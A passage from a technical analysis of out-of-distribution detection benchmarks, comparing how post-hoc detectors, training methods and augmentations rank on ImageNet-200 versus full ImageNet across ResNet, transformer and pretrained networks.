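Some of these rank changes reflect small differences in score. The top nine detectors on ImageNet-200 are within 2.2 points of one another, so a small change can move a detector several places. MSP falls from 2nd to 7th but ends up only 2.2 points behind ASH. KNN's fall is more serious, because KNN loses 10.5 points of AUROC between the two benchmarks, compared with 4.2 for ASH, and ends up almost five points below MSP.

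On far-OOD data, ASH ranks first on both ImageNet-200 and full ImageNet, so choosing the ImageNet-200 winner would also have given the best detector for full ImageNet. GradNorm's rank changes the most, rising from 15th on ImageNet-200 to 6th on full ImageNet. SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored average for the predicted class, rises from 12th to 5th.

### Newer detectors

Two later papers report scores for more detectors on both ImageNet benchmarks. Yahiaoui and colleagues test SCALE, the entropy-based score GEN and their own bounding-box detector. The version shown here, AggBBAS, averages its score over the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It measures box violations by either their number (EC) or their size (ED). In a revised version of their paper, ElAraby and colleagues test fDBD, NCI, which builds on neural collapse, and their own GROOD. GROOD places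 an artificial OOD reference point in feature space and measures how strongly an image would pull on it.

| Detector | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 84.84% | 81.36% |
| fDBD | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| AggBBAS-ED | 84.09% | 77.90% |
| GEN | 83.68% | 76.85% |
| AggBBAS-EC | 83.58% | 78.60% |
| NCI | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| GROOD | 83.4% | 78.91% |

Among these seven detectors, SCALE comes first on both ImageNet-200 and full ImageNet, but the order of the other six is almost reversed, with fDBD falling from second to last and GROOD rising from last to second. The rank correlation within the group is −0.19. Over all 26 detectors, including the original 19, it is 0.84, almost the same as for the 19 alone. ImageNet-200 separates strong detectors from weak ones well, but it is less reliable for ranking strong ones against each other, which is the comparison newer papers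 mostly make.

Differences in reported scores for the same detector add to the problem. ElAraby and colleagues report 82.9% for GEN on ImageNet-200, while Yahiaoui and colleagues report 83.68%, although both used the released OpenOOD networks. This 0.8-point gap is as large as the difference between fDBD and GROOD.

Copying baseline scores can also introduce errors. For far-OOD data on ImageNet-1K, Yahiaoui and colleagues list MDSEns at 74.25%, which is the MDS score from the row above. Zhang and colleagues list MDSEns at 67.52%. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) has a row labelled "Mahalanobis" with averages of 76.46% and 89.58%. These almost exactly match the maximum logit's scores, whereas the Mahalanobis detector gets 55.44% and 74.25%. A rank correlation calculated from these tables would place two of the weakest detectors too high.

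### What changes besides the number of classes

ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K differ in several ways at once, so their rank correlation isn't a measurement of scale alone.

| | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 1,000 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Penultimate features | 512 | 2,048 |
| Source of the weights | trained by the benchmark team | published by torchvision |
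| Networks behind each score | 3 | 1 |
| ID accuracy | 86.37% | 76.18% |
| OOD test and validation images | the same | the same |

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers more than one set of pretrained weights for ResNet-50. The example code on the OpenOOD leaderboard page loads the original set, IMAGENET1K_V1. The newer set was trained with the heavily regularized recipe for which Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct fell behind the maximum logit. Loading the newer set by mistake would change the ranking even with the same dataset and architecture.

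The two benchmarks share OOD images, which should make their rankings agree more. A detector that is good at textures benefits on both, and a flaw in a shared test set, such as the known objects in SSB-hard, can favour the same detectors on both. Tuning also uses the same OOD validation images.

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 both use ResNet-18s trained with nearly the same recipe, but they share no near-OOD dataset and only one far-OOD dataset, Textures. Their detector rankings agree about as well as those of the two ImageNet benchmarks, which use the same OOD images but different networks. The correlation between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 rankings is 0.90 on near-OOD data, against 0.83 for the two ImageNet benchmarks, and 0.77 on far-OOD data, against 0.76. With 19 detectors, the difference between 0.90 and 0.83 could be chance.

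The far-OOD scores are another hint that the network matters. Adding classes makes detection harder, as Huang and Li showed with networks of one type, yet eight of the 19 detectors do better on ImageNet-1K. For example, ReAct rises from 92.31% to 93.67% and GradNorm from 84.26% to 90.25%, while MSP falls from 90.13% to 85.23%. The larger network probably helps these eight, though training on five times as many images may also have given it better features.

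### A ResNet-18 trained on all 1,000 classes

The obvious control is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. Comparing it with the ImageNet-200 network would show the effect of more classes on the same architecture, and comparing it with the ResNet-50 would show the effect of a larger network on the same data.

Gao, He and colleagues (2025) provide part of this control in *TSRE*. Their detector clips each feature to its typical range on training images, then computes the energy score. They test it and seven other detectors on a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional network for phones, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Two of the seven, BATS and LAPS, also clip features at both ends. The OOD data are an older set of four datasets: iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places, and Textures.

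| Detector | ResNet-18, mean AUROC | ResNet-50, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TSRE | 94.20% | 95.28% |
| LAPS | 93.69% | 94.78% |
| DICE | 91.93% | 91.39% |
| ReAct | 91.40% | 93.08% |
| BATS | 91.06% | 93.59% |
| ODIN | 86.50% | 85.41% |
| Energy | 86.40% | 86.17% |
| MSP | 80.61% | 81.99% |

The rank correlation between the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 results is 0.88, calculated from the published averages. The top two detectors and the last one keep their ranks, so the order differs only among those in between. DICE beats ReAct and BATS on the ResNet-18 but loses to both on the ResNet-50. All eight detectors rank in the same order on the MobileNet-V2 as on the ResNet-18.

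In the OpenOOD results, ReAct's far-OOD lead over the energy score grows from 1.5 points on ImageNet-200 to 4.2 on ImageNet-1K. The larger network seems to add to this lead without being the main reason for it, because the lead is already 5.0 points on the ResNet-18 of Gao and colleagues, compared with 6.9 on their ResNet-50. The two sets of results use different OOD data and possibly different tuning, so they can't settle how much the classes and the training recipe each contribute.

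The control also has no near-OOD data and leaves out ASH, KNN and RMDS, so we can't use it to explain why ASH rises and KNN falls. It includes only eight detectors, and four of those are variations on clipping features.

Filling the gap would take little compute. Torchvision publishes a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K, and running it over its training images and the OpenOOD test images takes less compute than two epochs of training on ImageNet-200. The training recipe would still differ from the one used for ImageNet-200. Removing that difference would mean training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K with the ImageNet-200 settings, which would take about five times the compute of an ImageNet-200 run. The opposite control, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, would take a little more than twice the compute of training a ResNet-18 on the same data.

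### Why ASH rises and KNN falls

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in the field, which may have led researchers to develop some detectors that do well on only one kind of data. But Zhang's team evaluated all the detectors under one protocol, so inconsistent evaluation can't explain why a detector changes rank within their results.

The three small benchmarks allow a better test because they all use a ResNet-18 with 512 penultimate features and nearly the same recipe. The table shows each detector's near-OOD AUROC minus MSP's, in points.

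| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | −12.8 | −2.1 | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| ReAct | −0.9 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| KNN | +2.6 | −0.1 | −1.8 | −4.9 |

KNN loses its lead over MSP and falls behind it on ImageNet-200, where the vectors still have 512 numbers. On ImageNet-1K they have 2,048, which may make distances less informative and contribute to KNN's further fall, but longer vectors can't be the whole explanation.

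Most of ASH's improvement relative to MSP also comes before the architecture changes, with the gap shrinking by almost 11 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of training images, the same image size and mostly the same OOD images. They differ in the number of classes and, as a result, in the number of images per class and the network's accuracy. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that something about a ten-class ResNet-18 hurts ASH's performance.

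A small number of classes isn't enough to make ASH fail, however. Djurisic and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ASH, report results for a DenseNet-101 that was also trained on CIFAR-10. In this convolutional network, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Over six OOD datasets, the ASH-S variant averages 96.61% and the energy score 94.57%. On the three datasets that are also in OpenOOD's far-OOD group, ASH-S is ahead by 4.7 points on SVHN and 8.7 on Textures, and behind by 3.3 on Places365. On the ResNet-18, by contrast, ASH is almost 13 points behind energy on far-OOD data.

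So ASH's failure on CIFAR-10 depends on the combination of dataset and network, or on ASH's settings, since the two experiments may have used different variants or pruning rates. Running both variants at several pruning rates on the released ResNet-18s would show whether the settings are responsible.

The number of similar classes is a plausible cause of MSP's decline, and experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Huang and Li support it. But if it were the only cause, MSP's rank should fall steadily as classes are added. Its near-OOD rank instead rises from 5th on both CIFAR datasets to 2nd on ImageNet-200, then drops to 7th on full ImageNet. Something else must differ between ImageNet-200 and full ImageNet, and the obvious candidates are the network and its training recipe.

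Yahiaoui and colleagues give a cleaner example of a dataset-dependent effect, because they change only one step of their detector. The basic version compares an image with the boxes of the predicted class only, while the aggregated version also includes the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows near-OOD results for the variant that measures the size of violations.

| Benchmark | Predicted class only | Aggregated over classes | Gain in points |
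|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.70% | 90.76% | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.34% | 80.26% | 2.92 |
| ImageNet-200 | 79.93% | 84.09% | 4.16 |
| ImageNet-1K | 74.31% | 77.90% | 3.59 |

The measured gain from this aggregation step is clear on ImageNet-200 and close to the gain on ImageNet-1K, but a researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have discarded the step as useless. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this pattern to ambiguity between classes. A ten-class network is usually sure of its answer, so the other classes have almost no weight. A network with hundreds of classes more often splits the probability between similar ones, and the boxes of the most probable class may be the wrong ones. This explanation is still a conjecture, which one could test by checking whether aggregation helps most on images with a low top probability.

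### Vision Transformers and Swin

All the rankings so far come from convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer that works on 16-by-16-pixel image patches. Swin-T, a smaller transformer, limits attention to local windows and merges patches in deeper layers. Torchvision offers both with weights trained on ImageNet-1K.

The transformer scores below come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, except those for ReAct and GradNorm, which come from ElAraby and colleagues.

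| Detector | Near: ResNet-50 | Near: ViT-B/16 | Near: Swin-T | Far: ResNet-50 | Far: ViT-B/16 | Far: Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17% | 53.21% | 46.47% | 95.74% | 51.56% | 44.64% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 69.26% | 75.64% | 93.67% | 85.69% | 88.23% |
| RMDS | 76.99% | 80.09% | 78.34% | 86.38% | 92.60% | 92.34% |
| GEN | 76.85% | 76.30% | 78.97% | 89.76% | 91.35% | 90.98% |
| MSP | 76.02% | 73.52% | 76.75% | 85.23% | 86.04% | 86.30% |
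| SHE | 73.78% | 76.11% | 76.59% | 90.92% | 92.42% | 89.84% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 39.28% | 47.58% | 90.25% | 41.75% | 35.47% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 77.03% | 75.24% | 92.68% | 92.84% | 93.20% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 74.11% | 71.62% | 90.18% | 90.81% | 89.37% |
| MDS | 55.44% | 79.04% | 75.18% | 74.25% | 92.60% | 91.49% |
| AggBBAS-EC | 78.60% | 82.33% | 83.02% | 95.11% | 92.02% | 92.98% |

ASH falls from the best of the original detectors to chance level. ReAct loses eight points on near-OOD data with ViT-B/16 but less than two with Swin-T, where it still beats MSP on far-OOD data. RMDS leads MSP on near-OOD data by one point with the ResNet-50 and by 6.6 points with ViT-B/16. The plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance on near-OOD data with the ResNet-50 but comes close to RMDS with ViT-B/16.

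For the ten detectors above AggBBAS-EC, near-OOD ranks on ResNet-50 correlate at −0.31 with those on ViT-B/16 and at 0.24 with those on Swin-T. The ranks of the same ten correlate at 0.70 between ImageNet-200 with ResNet-18 and ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. With ten detectors, only correlations above about 0.65 are statistically significant, so the exact values for the transformers mean little. Still, replacing the ResNet-50 with a transformer trained on the same images seems to change the ranking more than going from 200 classes to 1,000 within the ResNet family.

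Djurisic and colleagues point out that the penultimate features of ResNet-50, DenseNet-101 and MobileNet-V2 are never negative, while those of ViT and Swin can be. This difference could break ASH. If four features have the values 3, 2, −2 and −4 and ASH-B keeps the largest two, it divides the original sum of −1 equally between them, so each becomes −1/2. The two features with the strongest positive evidence then count as negative evidence. ASH also sets the −2 and −4 to zero as if they were weak, although a negative feature with a negative weight can support a class.

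Their own detector, LTS, multiplies the logits by a factor that compares the sum of all features with the sum of the largest 5%. On transformers, they set negative features to zero before computing this factor. They report that this improves detection but give no figures for the comparison. This tests the explanation only for LTS, but one could try the same step with ASH without retraining.

Negative features can't fully explain these failures, because GradNorm does as badly as ASH even though its score uses the features' absolute values and so doesn't depend on their signs. Both transformers rescale their features shortly before the last layer, which may remove differences in size that GradNorm and ASH rely on, but this too is a conjecture.

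Training recipes may also contribute. Recipes for transformers usually include MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing, which harmed ReAct on ResNet-50s in the study by Krumpl and colleagues. Some of the drop in performance that looks like an effect of attention may therefore come from training. A fairer comparison would use a ResNet-50 and a transformer trained with the same augmentation and labels.

ReAct's results also depend on the transformer and the test data. On the older set of four OOD datasets, Djurisic and colleagues report an average AUROC for ReAct of 93.27% on ResNet-50, 80.74% on ViT-B/16 and 72.26% on Swin-S, a larger relative of Swin-T. Adding their scaling factor raises the ViT-B/16 and Swin-S averages to 84.24% and 79.99%. The order at the top can change even between two convolutional networks. On the same datasets, SCALE beats ASH-B by 0.65 points on ResNet-50 but trails it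 by 1.32 points on MobileNet-V2.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that transformers show no clear advantage in their tests because most post-hoc detectors were designed for convolutional networks. AggBBAS-EC fits that idea, since it has the best near-OOD score in the table on both transformers and needed only a change in which layer it monitors. It was also developed after the transformer results were public, so its developers could see where older detectors failed.

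### CLIP and DINOv2

There is little evidence on how detectors rank for models pretrained on much larger datasets. Zhang and colleagues compared only two detectors, MSP and the maximum logit, on CLIP and DINOv2.

Zero-shot CLIP limits the choice of detectors. It turns the image and a set of phrases naming each class into vectors and picks the class whose phrases match the image best, without any training on the 1,000 ID classes. Most of the detectors assume an ordinary trained classifier, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as incompatible with zero-shot CLIP. The one detector they found that was designed for CLIP amounts to MSP.

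The detectors are easier to run on DINOv2. With a linear probe, a last layer trained on ImageNet-1K while the rest of the network stays fixed, it has the features, weights and logits that KNN, RMDS or ReAct require. Running the 19 detectors on it would show whether the ImageNet-200 ranking holds after large-scale pretraining. DINOv2's lead over a supervised network was measured with the two simple scores, so it doesn't show whether ASH, KNN or RMDS would work best on DINOv2.

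## Do training methods and augmentations keep their gains on full ImageNet?

Post-hoc detectors can be applied to a larger network without retraining it, but training methods must be rerun on the larger dataset. Most training methods lose their near-OOD advantage by ImageNet-1K, and the decline begins at CIFAR-100, though some of their far-OOD gains last. By contrast, several augmentations hurt near-OOD detection on ImageNet-200 but improve it on ImageNet-1K.

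### How four methods change training

LogitNorm, from Wei and colleagues, removes an incentive in plain cross-entropy. Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The top probability is 0.94 and the loss 0.066. Doubling all the logits raises the probability to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003, although the network has learned nothing new about the image. Training therefore keeps making logits longer, and the network becomes overconfident. LogitNorm divides the logit vector z by its length first:

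$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}}=-\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

Doubling the logits now doesn't change the loss. The constant τ has to be small. At τ = 1, a ten-class network couldn't give the right class a probability above 0.24, because the largest entry of a vector of length one can't exceed the others by much. At τ = 0.04 the limit is practically 1 for both ten and 1,000 classes, so the number of classes doesn't by itself make the loss unusable.

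RotPred rotates each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a second output head to predict the angle. A network trained on dogs can detect when one is upside down, but its angle prediction should be less confident for an unfamiliar object. CIDER pulls the feature vectors of each class together, pushes the classes apart, and then detects unknown images by distance, as KNN does.

Outlier exposure (OE) adds a second term to the loss for an outlier image x′:

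$$L_{\text{OE}}=-\log p_y(x)-\frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x')$$

C is the number of classes and λ is the weight of the new term. The term is lowest when every class gets probability 1/C. The network therefore learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes for images that look like the outliers, which lets MSP detect them.

### LogitNorm from ten classes to a thousand

The table shows LogitNorm's AUROC beside plain MSP and the best post-hoc detector on each benchmark, from the results of Zhang and colleagues. (Two of LogitNorm's near-OOD values, for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, follow from the combined near and far averages in Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*.)

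| | MSP | LogitNorm | Best post-hoc detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03% | 92.33% | KNN, 90.64% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27% | 78.47% | maximum logit, 81.05% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34% | 82.66% | temperature scaling, 83.69% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.02% | 74.62% | ASH, 78.17% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73% | 96.74% | ViM, 93.48% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76% | 81.53% | RMDS, 82.92% |
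| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13% | 93.04% | ASH, 93.90% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.23% | 91.54% | ASH, 95.74% |

On near-OOD data, LogitNorm scores 4.3 points higher than MSP on CIFAR-10 but lower on every other dataset. On far-OOD data, it scores higher than MSP on every dataset, and its 6.3-point lead on ImageNet-1K is slightly larger than its lead on CIFAR-10. Three post-hoc detectors still score higher than LogitNorm on ImageNet-1K far-OOD data: ASH, ReAct (93.67%) and ViM (92.68%).

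Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that training methods excel on small datasets holds for a few methods on CIFAR-10, but not for those methods on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, RotPred reaches 92.68% on near-OOD data, and CIDER's 90.71% is level with KNN on a plain network. On CIFAR-100, with the same number of images and the same ResNet-18, RotPred falls almost four points below MSP and CIDER about seven points below KNN, while VOS comes within 0.12 points of the maximum logit without passing it. The number of classes, or the number of images per class, seems to matter more than dataset size.

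Their suggested explanation is that more sophisticated training may need larger models or longer schedules. Abrahao tested longer schedules for LogitNorm on CIFAR-100. With MSP, its near-OOD score was 78.60% after 100 epochs and 78.59% after 400, while plain training gained 1.4 points over the same increase. Longer training therefore did not help LogitNorm, at least on that dataset.

The ImageNet-200 results are the most useful for this question because the benchmark team trained everything on that dataset from scratch. None of the nine training methods that use no outlier data beats plain MSP on near-OOD images. On far-OOD images, NPOS scores 94.49%, 0.6 points above ASH, and the difference is significant with three runs of each method (t ≈ 3.7).

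A training method can also produce a network that works well with only one kind of score. In Abrahao's own ImageNet-200 runs, the LogitNorm network gets 81.02% on near-OOD data with MSP but 29.67% with energy, so energy usually ranks an unknown image as more familiar than a known one. This may be because the loss doesn't constrain the length of the logits, which energy depends on. Yet LogitNorm with energy gets 91.04% on CIFAR-10, so an unconstrained length doesn't always do harm.

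PFS, a 2025 method, has the same problem with KNN. It uses outlier images to push unfamiliar features into directions that don't affect the last layer's output. In Abrahao's reimplementation on CIFAR-10, it scores 93.75% with MSP and 14.38% with KNN.

### Thirty epochs of fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues ran a different kind of experiment on ImageNet-1K. When a method had no official checkpoint, they fine-tuned the already trained torchvision ResNet-50 for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.

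This fine-tuning is very light. Summed over all updates, its learning rates come to at most 0.6% of those in a 100-epoch run on the same images, with the same batch size and a cosine schedule starting at 0.1. The sum doesn't determine exactly how far the weights can move, but a network that starts with features learned by plain cross-entropy will probably keep much of them.

LogitNorm may be more badly affected than most methods. Its loss doesn't depend on the length of the logit vector, so it can change the direction of the long logit vectors that cross-entropy has produced but can't directly shorten them.

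It is harder than it should be to find out which methods had official checkpoints. In the README of its repository, the OpenOOD team describes three groups of ImageNet-1K networks:

- the plain ResNet-50 from torchvision;
- networks that the team trained itself, "such as MOS, CIDER";
- official checkpoints of augmentation methods, such as AugMix and PixMix.

The only official checkpoints on this list are for augmentation methods. LogitNorm and RotPred don't appear on it by name. Their ImageNet-1K accuracies, 76.45% and 76.55%, are close to the torchvision network's 76.18%, which is consistent with fine-tuning but doesn't prove it.

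Fine-tuning did affect detection. LogitNorm beats MSP on far-OOD data, although some of that lead could come from scoring normalized logits rather than from the new weights. CIDER scores 92.18% on far-OOD data, two points above KNN on the plain network, but falls two points below it on near-OOD data. MOS, which sorts classes into groups, is more than three points behind MSP on ordinary near-OOD data but leads it by 66.17% to 60.79% in the full-spectrum test.

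The comparison is weakened further by the lack of ImageNet-1K results for CSI, VOS and NPOS, the last of which leads in far-OOD detection on ImageNet-200. A low ImageNet-1K score can mean that a method doesn't scale or that it got a weaker trial, but a missing result isn't evidence of either.

The near-OOD losses are easier to interpret because they also appear on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where no networks were fine-tuned. To check the other results, one could fine-tune the released plain ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200 with LogitNorm for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and compare it with the LogitNorm network trained from scratch. If the two networks detect OOD inputs equally well, the ImageNet-1K trial was probably fair. The fine-tuning would take about a third of the compute of one ImageNet-200 training run.

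### Outlier images that resemble the test images

OE has no ImageNet-1K result because the benchmark does not allow outlier data there. On the smaller benchmarks, its gain over plain MSP varies widely.

| | Near-OOD gain in points | Far-OOD gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 1.5 | −1.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the similarity between the outliers (TIN-597) and one of the test sets (Tiny ImageNet). Abrahao's separate scores for the two near-OOD datasets strongly support this. With OE, MSP's AUROC rises from 80.86% to 99.92% on Tiny ImageNet but stays at about 77.5% on CIFAR-10 images.

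The loss trains the network to give even probabilities on images like the outliers and has no term for any other unknown image. If shrunken ImageNet photographs look recognisably different from CIFAR images, the network can satisfy the loss by responding to that difference. This shortcut isn't available on ImageNet-200, where the outliers and the ID images both come from ImageNet-1K. The small gain there fits this explanation, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

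Abrahao offers another explanation, that OE adjusts the boundary around the known classes rather than covering the space of unknown images. On a plain CIFAR-10 network, outlier features have an average cosine similarity of 0.714 to the nearest class mean, compared with 0.719 for near-OOD test images, and the feature lengths also match closely. Abrahao then trained with parts of the outlier data.

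| Outliers used, by similarity to the nearest class | Number | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.03% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99% |
| 0.85 to 1 | 13,035 | 94.45% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.14% |

The most similar outliers do as well as the full set with less than half the images. But the group that barely helps is also less than a tenth as large as the others, a problem Abrahao acknowledges. Between the two groups of comparable size, similarity makes a difference of only half a point. OE also didn't help the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images, as it should have if it improved the boundary in general.

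GEODE is Abrahao's attempt to get the same effect without outlier images. For each of the 512 features, it shuffles the values among the images in a batch, which produces vectors with realistic numbers in unrealistic combinations. It then adds a penalty that pulls the length of each artificial vector h towards a target:

$$L_{\text{ood}}=(\lVert h\rVert-s^2\alpha r)^2$$

Here r is the average length of ID features, s is the cosine similarity of h to the nearest class mean, and α is usually 0.2. A vector with s = 0.9 gets a target length of 16% of r, and one with s = 0.1 gets a target near zero. The scaling is meant to leave some structure near the classes for distance scores such as KNN.

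ImageNet-200 is the largest dataset in Abrahao's experiments, and GEODE with MSP already does worse than the plain network there. It scores 82.28% on near-OOD and 89.15% on far-OOD data, about one point lower on each, despite training for 200 epochs, at least twice as many as the plain network. With KNN, Abrahao reports a small near-OOD gain, from 80.40% to 80.59%, but Zhang and colleagues report 81.57% for the plain network, which would put GEODE below it.

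Abrahao attributes GEODE's difficulty on ImageNet-200 to the number of classes. The theory behind GEODE assumes that the class means spread out evenly in feature space, which holds less well as the number of classes approaches the number of features. The ratio of classes to features is 0.39 for ImageNet-200 on a ResNet-18 and 0.49 for ImageNet-1K on a ResNet-50. If the explanation is right, full ImageNet should be no easier for GEODE.

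### Six augmentations at both scales

Zhang and colleagues tested six augmentation methods on both ImageNet benchmarks. StyleAugment repaints images in other styles, RandAugment applies random operations, and AugMix blends an image with distorted copies of itself. DeepAugment passes images through a second network with altered weights. PixMix mixes pairs of images, and RegMixup adds blended images to the ordinary ones. The table shows how many points AUROC with ASH changes under each method, compared with plain training.

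| Augmentation | Near, ImageNet-200 | Near, ImageNet-1K | Far, ImageNet-200 | Far, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | +0.49 | +3.99 | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| RandAugment | −0.82 | +1.64 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| PixMix | −1.02 | +0.75 | +1.11 | −3.57 |
| StyleAugment | −1.73 | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.84 |
| DeepAugment | −1.77 | +0.97 | −0.06 | −1.84 |
| RegMixup | −3.00 | +0.28 | −1.16 | −0.39 |

On near-OOD data, five of the six methods lower the score on ImageNet-200, but all six raise it on ImageNet-1K. A researcher who tested only the ResNet-18 would have kept AugMix and dropped the rest. On far-OOD data the trend reverses, and five of the six lower the score on ImageNet-1K. PixMix has the best far-OOD effect of the six on ImageNet-200 and the worst on ImageNet-1K.

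Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on features that only happen to appear with a class. This effect should improve detection at both scales, so it can't explain the near-OOD losses on ImageNet-200.

The order of the six augmentations' near-OOD effects is more consistent across the two benchmarks than their sign. AugMix ranks first and RandAugment second on both, and the rank correlation is 0.71, though six methods are too few for statistical significance. Every augmentation's effect relative to plain training is 1.8 to 3.5 points higher on ImageNet-1K. This shift could come from the plain network that all six are compared against. On ImageNet-1K, that network is a single ResNet-50 trained by torchvision, while official checkpoints of the augmentation methods come from other groups that used different training schedules.

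The AugMix network's accuracy, 77.63%, matches that of the AugMix network in the study by Krumpl and colleagues, so the two probably share the same published weights. That network was trained for 180 epochs. If so, part of the 3.99 points may come from the long schedule. Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence against this, having found that longer training alone had little effect on ImageNet-200 when the maximum logit was the detection score.

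Network size may also explain why the gains differ between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, since a ResNet-18 may be too small to benefit from heavily altered images. DeepAugment and PixMix lower the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-200 but raise the ResNet-50's on ImageNet-1K. Training the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200 with and without AugMix, for the same number of epochs, would show how much the network contributes.

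Despite these doubts, AugMix with ASH has the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K in the benchmark paper, 82.16%. Zhang and colleagues say that post-hoc detectors are more effective at large scale, but this result combines a post-hoc detector (ASH) with a change in training (AugMix).

### A harmful recipe and a method trained from scratch

The clearest effect to carry over from the small testbed is a drop in detection performance from some training methods. Xiong and colleagues added the ingredients of torchvision's newer training recipe one at a time to a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200. Random erasing, random image operations and weight averaging hardly affected detection. Mixup lowered the maximum logit's AUROC, averaged over the near and far groups, from 87.00% to 84.00%, and label smoothing also clearly lowered it. With KNN, no ingredient changed AUROC by more than about a point.

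The published ResNet-50s for ImageNet-1K show the same pattern on a larger scale. Switching from the old weights to the new ones lowers detection performance from 83.02% to 72.84% for the maximum logit, but only from 80.64% to 79.91% for KNN.

Much of the loss in detection performance comes from the last layer. When Xiong and colleagues retrained only that layer, without mixup or label smoothing, detection with the maximum logit on ImageNet-1K recovered to 83.08%, but its FPR@95 was still 63.11%, ten points worse than with the old weights.

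They also developed a training method, AugRevise, and trained it on all 1,000 classes from scratch, for 100 epochs from a learning rate of 0.1. This is the kind of trial that the fine-tuned methods in the benchmark didn't get. AugRevise keeps the harmless augmentations, drops label smoothing, and adds a loss that separates blended images from ordinary ones. If m is the larger share in a blend, the added loss is lowest when

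$$\frac{\sum_c e^{z_c(\text{blend})}}{\sum_c e^{z_c(\text{original})}}=m$$

For a half-and-half blend, this means an energy gap of log 2, about 0.69. The blended images serve as outliers, so the method needs no outlier dataset. Finally, AugRevise retrains the last layer as in the repair above.

The table gives the gain in points over plain training, again averaged over near- and far-OOD data. NNGuide is a post-hoc detector that multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training images.

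| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 3.33 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| KNN | 2.59 | 0.46 | 1.92 |
| NNGuide | 3.67 | 1.48 | 0.49 |

All nine gains are positive, so a training method can improve detection at full scale when it gets a full training run. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because the paper's table has no standard deviations and the plain ResNet-50 is again torchvision's, which was trained with a different schedule and fewer augmentations. The KNN gain on ImageNet-200 also depends on the baseline. Xiong and colleagues list 86.54% for the plain network, but Zhang and colleagues' scores average 87.37%, which would put AugRevise 0.4 points below the plain network.

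On ImageNet-1K, AugMix with ASH scores higher than AugRevise, whose results Xiong and colleagues describe as state of the art. The near and far scores that Zhang and colleagues report for AugMix with ASH average 89.1%, almost two points above AugRevise's best average of 87.17%, which uses NNGuide. Xiong and colleagues' lower figure for AugMix, 82.08%, is with MSP. The obvious next test is to run ASH on the AugRevise network.
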